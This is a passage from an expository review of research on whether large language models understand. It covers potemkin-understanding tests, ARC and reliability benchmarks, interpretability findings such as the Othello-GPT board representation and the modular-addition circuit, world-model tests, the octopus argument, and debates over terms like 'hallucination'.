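Mancoridis and colleagues also measured incoherence. In one test, a model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then has to classify its own text in a separate conversation. In another, a model that has answered an exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them and grades the answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but later rejected this answer.

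The published rates need some care. Where random guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate, so that 1 means no better than chance:

| Test | Published rate | Errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

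Incoherence varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself about its own examples in 32% of cases, compared with under 2% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. But o3-mini disagreed with its own grading in 33% of cases, slightly more than average.

Comparing what a model can produce with what it can judge is a little older. Leyton-Brown and Shoham note that West and colleagues distinguished in 2023 between producing expert output and understanding it, and pointed out that the two may be related differently in people and language models. West and colleagues called this the generative AI paradox.

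### Criticisms of the potemkin tests

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a detailed criticism on the discussion forum *LessWrong*, objects that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in a further analysis, where they counted a model as having passed only if it had also recognised several examples correctly. Models that met this stricter standard were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. A definition may be too weak a keystone, but strengthening it in this way didn't remove the potemkins.

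The post's complaint about the missing human baseline is harder to answer. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give the same tests to people. Some of the tasks look hard. For the psychological concepts, a model had to write an example that showed two named biases and avoided a third, so it could understand each bias and still fail at the combination. The post also objects to the doubled rates, but its table wrongly halves every rate, including those for producing and editing examples, which had never been doubled.

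The framework also assumes that a model has a single interpretation, which gives each string one fixed label. But a language model can accept a poem in nine conversations and reject it in the tenth. Some errors counted as potemkins may therefore be occasional slips, and asking each question once can't distinguish these from a stable misunderstanding.

Asking a model to recognise a correct definition can also be a weak test of understanding. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions that researchers had altered to make them wrong. All the models accepted 69 of the altered definitions. Both of the models that reasoned before answering accepted another 78 that at least one other model rejected. One such definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, without specifying that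 the failure must be in the primary component. In some cases, a model identified the problem in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition. The error in the standby example is subtle, though, and a person who understood the term might easily read the missing words into it.

### A retest with grid puzzles

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to newer models and to rules that the models had to work out. They used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Besides this standard task, five models were given five others for each rule: write a program for it, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a valid pair, repair an invalid one, and work backwards from an output grid to an input. Programs checked the answers.

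On 400 well-known puzzles, the models solved 63% to 89% of the standard tasks but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score, 63.4%, compared with 72.9% for MiniMax M2.5, but it passed all five other tasks on 38.6% of the puzzles, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 88% on the standard tasks but did no better than Kimi on the other tasks.

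Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and asked five more questions, either setting each of the five tasks once or setting one typical task five times. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with the five different tasks and in 20.2% with the repeated task. When they left out the task of inventing a pair, which gave erratic results, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. For these puzzles at least, much of the apparent gap between different uses of a rule may be ordinary unreliability.

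Beger and colleagues also compared the models' programs with their other answers. Where a program had passed the puzzle's own examples but an answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. They take this as direct evidence of potemkins, but a low figure is close to inevitable because a correct program and a wrong answer must disagree. The cases of agreement come from programs that passed the examples but still differed from the intended rule. The comparison does show that most of the errors didn't come from consistently following a slightly different rule. It doesn't show how often models contradict a rule they have stated correctly, because it leaves out all their correct answers.

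Even so, the models sometimes wrote a correct program and then gave an answer that conflicted with it. This is a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's shortcut, which assumes that a model will reliably apply any procedure it gives as an explanation. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the program and taking its output as the answer.

No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles, which couldn't have been in the training data. Beger and colleagues kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three team members solved the standard version, but they didn't measure how many people would pass all five tasks. We therefore can't tell how far the models fall below people, which was also the main gap in the 2025 study. The models mostly had little time to reason, and some of the invalid pairs may fit another rule that also explains the examples.

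### Easy questions and new problems

Google DeepMind's benchmark Humanity's First Exam measures reliability directly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, made up of text and images, which cover 20 basic abilities. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model has to solve each task, and slight variations of it, every time. (Repeated questions can also help to show whether a model has a piece of knowledge, but here they test whether it can be relied on.)

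The exam came out on 24 November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering every question correctly in 92.4% of the groups of related questions. When one right answer per group was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%, so nearly all of these failures were on tasks that the models could do.

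The share of individual answers that were right could be higher than the 92.4% score. If each group had ten answers, for example, and at least one was right in every group, between about 93% and 99% of the individual answers could have been right. The score also doesn't estimate how often people meet such errors, because Google has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This keeps the exam difficult but makes it less like a random sample of everyday questions.

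*TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well AI agents solve problems in theoretical physics autonomously. When the problems in such a test are new, a model can't have memorised the answers and has to use the concepts instead of defining them, so a good score is much stronger evidence of understanding than a good score on an exam made of familiar questions. The same is true of research results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Uzunoglu and colleagues say AI models contributed to in 2026. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow that one success could be enough in a subject made up entirely of open problems. For example, anyone who settled whether P equals NP would need no further evidence that they understand the theory of computing.

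For other subjects, their two conditions help to compare the two kinds of evidence. If a model solved all of 50 new problems drawn at random, its true average would be above 0.94 with 95% confidence, which exceeds a passing grade of 0.7. But a sample of 50 can't rule out absurd answers to up to 5.8% of such problems. Humanity's First Exam tests the second condition more directly, since a wrong answer to an elementary question is often absurd. However, it is too small to confirm that a model meets a limit of 0.05%, because a perfect score on 544 randomly chosen questions would only show that the rate of absurd answers was below about 0.55%.

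Giving the same model both elementary and hard questions would also let an evaluator check Leyton-Brown and Shoham's expectation that a model with gaps in its elementary knowledge would fail on harder questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on elementary tasks don't settle this by themselves, and some may be failures to read an image. To claim that a model understands physics in Leyton-Brown and Shoham's sense, an evaluator would have to add several thousand simpler questions, including some that no examiner would normally think of asking, to a set of 50 hard ones.

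## Understanding defined by internal structure and contact with the world

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that produces intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, this machine would understand if its answers were good enough. People who find that hard to accept usually want more than good answers. Some require a certain organisation inside the model, and others require a connection between its words and the things they stand for.

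### Three tiers of internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding: the model connects many descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation, called a feature.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects features into facts, and updates them when the world changes.
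- Principled understanding: the model replaces memorised cases with one compact procedure, called a circuit, that produces them all.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. A layer seems to represent far more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. To separate the features, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the layer's activations through a much larger hidden layer. Training penalised the autoencoder unless most of its hidden neurons stayed close to zero, which encouraged it to give each feature its own neuron.

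One feature in Claude responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature reached its highest activity only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general detector of bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

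The feature can therefore change what the model writes. But its activation never reaches ten times the normal maximum without intervention, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge a dispute over whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses or sometimes pick up statistical artefacts.

### A circuit for modular addition

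The clearest example of principled understanding comes from a much smaller network. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind most language models, on sums with a modulus of 113, such as 55 + 71 = 13. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

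Beckmann and Queloz explain the procedure it had learned. The model turns each number into an angle. With modulus P, the number a becomes the angle A = 360° × k × a/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The circuit then works in three steps:

1. Find the sine and cosine of the angles A and B for the two numbers.
2. Combine them with the standard formulas for adding angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

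sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. Give each possible answer, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C matches A + B.

For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, A is 270° and B is 150°. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2. The circuit doesn't have to subtract 12, because A + B = 420°, which is the same point on the circle as 60°.

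With k = 1, the numbers next to the right answer score almost as well as it does. The model therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores. With three frequencies, the clock example gives:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
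| 8 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

At k = 2, the wrong answer 8 scores as high as the right answer, 2, but the other frequencies rule it out. The trained model used five frequencies. Using several matters more with its modulus of 113 than on a 12-hour clock, because at k = 1 the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer.

The researchers measured the circuit and the memorised sums separately by disabling different parts of the network during training. The circuit formed while the network still relied mainly on memorisation for its answers. Training also penalised large weights, and this penalty gradually removed the memorised sums. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only during this last phase.

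Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it connects many facts through one principle and works on new cases. But a pocket calculator also has a compact circuit for addition. On their account, the difference is presumably that the network learned its procedure from examples, which is a fact about its history rather than its structure.

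Large language models can use several mechanisms for one task. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92, while others determine its last digit (5) and its last two digits (95). Beckmann and Queloz describe such models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general procedures, which work in parallel, and the combined output of some can override that of others. They therefore ask which mechanisms handle a particular task, instead of whether the model as a whole understands.

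### The Othello board

Beckmann and Queloz's discussion of state-of-the-world understanding relies mainly on the board game Othello. When a player places a disc, they flip every opposing disc trapped in a line between it and another of their discs. Discs can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current state of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained small language models, called Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorisation couldn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers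 removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the random training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the version trained on random games, but on about 25% for an untrained model. Training had therefore put information about the board into the activations.

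Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed a change to one square. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 for the predictions made before the change. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information, since it responded correctly to boards that could not have occurred in its training data.

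The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and these were almost perfect. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so the model represents the same disc in opposite ways from one move to the next, which defeats a linear probe for "black". Nanda and colleagues also found that the model relied less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

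### Different routes to the same state

A high share of legal moves is weak evidence that a model represents the world accurately. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of earlier moves, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

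They propose tests for any world that consists of a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one and not the other. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. With L(s) for the set of continuations that the model accepts after sequence s, the tests are:

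Compression: if s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state, L(s₁) = L(s₂)

Distinction: if they lead to different states, L(s₁) and L(s₂) differ where the true sets of continuations differ

The researchers trained transformers on directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random ones. The first found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

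They also applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. In the table, compression is the average score over pairs of routes to the same state, and distinction is the share of true differences between states that the model captured. The last column gives the share of complete routes or games that stayed valid when the researchers replaced 1% of the model's moves with random legal ones. The Othello figures for legal moves and probes come from Li and colleagues.

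| Model | Next move legal | Best probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction | Valid with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | ≈ 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Manhattan, random routes | ≈ 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Othello, championship games | 94.8% | 90.6% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 98.3% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-route model's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's own. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were more than occasional slips.

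The compression test is very strict, though. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and fails the pair if the model rejects any of them after the second route. If the 30 results were independent, a model that accepted 97.7% of the continuations after the second route would still fail about half the pairs. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other also counts as a failure. The random-route model scored only 0.50 on this test, but 97% of its routes stayed valid when random detours replaced half of its turns.

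Vafa and colleagues gave language models a similar test with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often judged the same new clue differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans. Evaluators would need to repeat this test with current models, which are much more capable.

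### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on orbits makes the same advance in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They used an inductive bias probe, which involves training a model further on a small new task and examining how it generalises. A model that has learned Newton's laws should generalise in ways that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

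The transformer learned from 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of variation that predictions account for.) The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

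Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because a search for a formula may return a different one each time if no simple formula fits. The formulas do show that the model didn't generalise by Newton's law. In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given the force at 10 of the 450 positions in each orbit, and mostly estimated the rest badly. These models can presumably state the law of gravitation, so their failure looks like a potemkin, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

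Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were entered. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Its representation of the coordinates was still inaccurate after training, so it couldn't work out the distances needed to work out gravity. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating.

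They also varied how many past positions a model could see. These are the approximate R² values for probes that read two kinds of quantity from its activations:

| Past positions visible | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the model had to work from the planet's current motion, and its activations contained the forces. It predicted the orbit more accurately with 100 positions, which let it fit an ellipse.

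This is a useful correction to the idea that transformers can't learn such laws, but it doesn't repeat the 2025 test. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used probes and didn't check whether the two-position model applied forces to new tasks. For short time steps, a planet's acceleration is also roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

A model that holds two positions and predicts the third therefore already has almost everything a linear probe needs to calculate the force.

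### The octopus and the ambiguity barrier

Some critics argue that a model could have all this structure and still not know what its words are about. The best-known version of this argument is in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. Because text contains only the expressions, they argue, a system trained on text alone cannot learn this relation, however much text it receives.

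In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other person asks for help building a coconut catapult, and later for advice on fighting off a bear with sticks. The octopus can send an encouraging reply, but it doesn't know what coconuts, sticks or bears are, so it can't work out any useful advice.

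The practical part of this prediction has aged badly, since chatbots now give detailed advice on unfamiliar practical problems. They have read far more than two islanders' messages, including many descriptions of bears. The argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus being caught, however, and Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, restates it without any prediction about performance. It has four premises:

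1. A language is a one-to-one mapping between a set of concepts and a set of words.
2. Training gives a language model the words and their probabilities in each context, but neither the concepts nor the mapping.
3. Communities in two very different worlds could have no concepts in common and yet use equally many words with almost the same probabilities.
4. The choice of words is arbitrary, so the second community could use the same words as the first.

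The same text would then fit both worlds, so the model couldn't determine which community's concepts its words express. Nissani calls this the ambiguity barrier and concludes that language models can't understand their own dialogues.

Othello is a small, real example of such ambiguity. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged, so no one could tell from a complete set of random legal games which of two opposite corners is A1. But Nissani's third premise needs much more than this. It rests on the principle that whatever exists is possible. The existence of a community with certain word probabilities shows that those probabilities are possible, but not that they are possible for people who share none of its concepts.

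### Replies from reference, shared structure and perception

One reply is that a speaker's own knowledge doesn't have to determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. On this view, a model's words refer to things in our world because people in our world wrote its training text, even though a different world could have produced the same text. This answers Nissani on reference, but reference doesn't require much understanding. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts even though the octopus doesn't know what to do with one.

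Another reply is that language and the world share a structure. The distributional hypothesis, which Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces to the linguist Zellig Harris, holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If the relations between words mirror the relations between things, a model that learns how words relate also learns much about how things relate. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, provide some evidence for this. Seven language models trained on Othello moves learned very similar representations of the board and reached up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". The move lists may leave the board's orientation open, but they rule out almost every other arrangement of the squares. Natural language has far more structure than Othello, which should narrow the possibilities further,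 though nobody has shown that it narrows them to one.

Many current models learn from more than text. Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained only on linguistic form, and they allow that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. For example, a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge would distinguish our world from one where the same words describe something else. Models trained to carry out tasks also get evidence from the results. A program runs or fails regardless of what the model writes about it.

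The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to images also weakens Nissani's second premise. Nissani's argument that people have concepts rests partly on neurons in the human brain, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" cells, that respond to one person or thing across different kinds of stimulus. The feature responds to the bridge across languages and in pictures. If such responses are evidence of a concept in a brain, they should be at least some evidence of one in a model.

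### Where structure and performance disagree

The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Partway through training, the modular addition network contained the circuit but still failed most unseen sums, so it had the structure for principled understanding before it could pass a test. A table of all 12,769 possible sums would pass every test without any such structure. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar problem in language models. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit that handled the logic correctly, but other mechanisms overwhelmed it when the premises sounded implausible. On a behavioural test, the model would appear not to understand logic, even though it had a procedure that could have given the right answer.

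Structural tests can also give conflicting results. Probes read about 91% of squares correctly from the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, but its compression score was zero. The version trained on random games passed both tests. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested another transformer, trained on 20 million games, on new tasks in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves, which suggests it had learned what it needed to predict moves and less about the rest of the board.

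The model's performance on more natural tasks shows that learning to predict moves taught it something useful about the board, even though the random labels gave little sign of this. When both transformers were trained to say which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%.

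## Whether the words can be made precise

Two tests of understanding can give conflicting results for the same network, and two researchers can disagree about whether the Sherlock Holmes reply is a hallucination. Some researchers respond by proposing better definitions. Others object to the words themselves, because they think a term borrowed from human psychology will mislead readers however carefully someone defines it.

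### How researchers use "hallucination"

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) trace an early use of "hallucination" to computer vision in 2000, when it meant adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurry image, which was the program's purpose. They searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023 and collected 333 papers that define the word for language models. Some of these papers took their definition from an earlier one, so there are fewer than 333 distinct definitions, but no single one dominates. Within machine translation alone, different authors called hallucinated text "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". A fluent translation that leaves out half the sentence would fit the second description but not the first, because it is inadequate but hardly irrelevant.

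Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, the audit found that definitions of "hallucination" had drifted, and that researchers define the term differently from how affected users experience the problem. Kim and colleagues cite the same audit as showing that the share of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

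Kim and colleagues' audit, from October 2026, covers 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The share that requires confidence is probably lower, because "plausible" is a much weaker condition. Kim and colleagues argue that almost everything a current model writes is fluent enough to seem plausible. Only 23% of the papers distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty.

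They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 wanted hallucination kept separate from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The sample is small, and it is easier to agree that the two differ than to agree on how to separate them. Still, confusing them has practical consequences. About 14 of the 91 papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge to fix their errors, but about 10 of those had never checked whether rewording the question or changing the settings was enough.

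### Dropping the mental vocabulary

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, want writers to stop describing these systems in human terms. They object to "hallucinating" and "reasoning", and to less obvious words. Saying that a model "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention, and saying that it "lied" implies that it intended to communicate something. Phrases like "ChatGPT helps the students" also draw attention away from the people responsible for what happens, who are those who build and use the product.

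The best argument for caution with words like "understand" dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The name assumed what the researchers were supposed to show. McDermott advised them to call the loop "G0034" and then see whether they could persuade anyone that it did some part of understanding.

A longer paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) suggests substitutes for anthropomorphic terms, which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. An "answer" becomes an "output", "image recognition" becomes "image labeling", and a chatbot is "good for" a task instead of "good at" it. Some of these substitutes are also more informative than the originals. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that a regulator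 who reads that a system "recognizes" something still doesn't know what the system is supposed to do.

But new words don't settle the disputes about measurement. If both researchers in the Holmes case wrote "incorrect output" instead of "hallucination", they would still disagree, because they use different reference standards. "Output" also doesn't separate a confident error from an admission of uncertainty, so researchers would need to define further terms. Bender and Inie could fairly reply that this is an advantage, because nobody has intuitions about G0034 and a reader would have to look up the definition.

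Another objection is that human terms may do little harm. Stephen Downes, commenting on these proposals, points out that we talk about pets, appliances and the weather in the same way, and asks whether anyone is fooled. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This suggests that labels affect expectations, but it doesn't show that someone who reads that a chatbot hallucinated will conclude that it perceives things.

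### Replacing the word or defining it

Other critics object only to the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues report two complaints that Østergaard and a co-author made in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model has no senses, and its errors come from its data and prompts. The second is that the metaphor links a fault in a product with a symptom of mental illness, which could add to the stigma patients face.

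Ji and colleagues defended the metaphor in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). A hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and hallucinated text likewise seems to rest on a real context when it doesn't. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a psychological hallucination deceives the person having it, while hallucinated text deceives the reader.

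The main alternatives to "hallucination" are "fabrication", which about 40% of the practitioners in Venkit and colleagues' survey preferred, and "confabulation", a clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Maleki and colleagues like "fabrication" but warn that "confabulation" also has links to mental illness. However, "fabrication" normally implies intent. Bender and Inie would reject it for that reason, since they deny that these systems can "make up" facts.

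Researchers don't agree on what the replacement terms mean either. Maleki and colleagues list three papers that use "fabrication". In one, the word means plausible but inaccurate responses. In another, it means text that is cogent but not necessarily true, which could include text that happens to be true. The third doesn't define it. Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also define "confabulation" in conflicting ways.

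Liu and colleagues want to keep "hallucination" and define it, because they think the word is too well established for a ban to work. They see the field's problem as having too many definitions, each of which captures part of the subject. Kim and colleagues keep the word because they reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist under every rewording, and they need a broader term that also covers errors that rewording corrects.

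Liu and colleagues argue that a shared definition helps to predict which solutions will transfer between tasks such as summaries, trivia questions and web agents, even if people who work on each task can solve their own problem. For example, giving a model documents to search changes which parts of the reference world it can access. This helps a lot with questions that the documents answer, but barely helps when the relevant facts are the current state of a running program.

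Even when a term is precisely defined, readers may still understand it in its everyday sense. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that terms such as "hallucination" and "introspection" have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one, and that this ambiguity helps people who promote AI. They call it strategic polysemy in an abstract that the linguistics blog Language Log reprinted in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). A company can report a lower "hallucination rate" under a technical definition while customers take it to mean that the product makes fewer things up. Publishing the definition next to the number helps only people who read it.

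### Whether the mental terms are literally true

Even if researchers agreed on a definition of "hallucination", a deeper dispute would remain about words like "know", "believe" and "understand". Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), and found them split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language. Models have improved enormously since then, but better performance won't necessarily end the disagreement, because part of it is about what counts as understanding.

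Mental terms help people write prompts, anticipate what a chatbot will do and describe its errors, as the Blog of the APA's *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI* (2024) acknowledges. People who use them this way can deny that they mean them literally, but then it is unclear what they do mean. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines ontological, legal, communicative and psychological arguments for phrases such as "trustworthy AI". Only an ontological argument depends on the system having the property, because a term can be easy to communicate, or match how people already think, without being true of the system.

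Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warns against taking words like "knows" literally when they are applied to these models. A model may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan argues that this is information about which words follow which, and that knowing where Burundi is takes something more. He accepts "knows" as shorthand, as long as people remember that it is shorthand. He also distinguishes the model itself from the larger system that contains it, and thinks such words are more appropriate if that system can check its claims against the world. Many current products search the web and run programs, so his warning applies less directly to them than to the models of 2022.

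The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance sets a lower bar for having beliefs. We could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing its code, but it is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, then work out what a sensible player would do. In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations, and even a thermostat has them in a very thin sense. He holds that there is no further fact to discover about whether the system has beliefs.

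This makes belief partly an empirical question, and the strategy sometimes fails with language models. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then had trouble using it, which the strategy would not have predicted.

Dispositionalists treat such cases differently. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for one, describes a belief as a cluster of tendencies to say, do, infer and feel certain things. If someone has only some of these tendencies, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she has the belief. A model that can recall a fact in one direction but not in reverse, as with Oasis and the Boardwalk, seems to be in this position. Calderon and colleagues would say that it doesn't know the fact, while a dispositionalist would prefer to report which questions it can answer. Feelings are a harder problem for this view, since a language model may have none.

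In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the strongest position, arguing that systems like ChatGPT literally have knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They leave consciousness aside. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that answering implies knowing things, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. They reject the objection that a model is "just" predicting words, because we can't infer what something is unable to do at a higher level from how it works at a low level. They also reject the view that hallucinations count against understanding, because people make confident mistakes too.

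This argument depends mainly on its first step, the claim that ChatGPT answers questions. Bender and Inie deny that it answers questions at all, because they think answering requires an intention to communicate. If they are right, Cappelen and Dever's chain of inferences loses its first premise. But if ChatGPT does answer questions in the ordinary sense, it is hard to deny that it knows some things. New benchmark results are unlikely to change either side's view, since both agree about what text the system produces.

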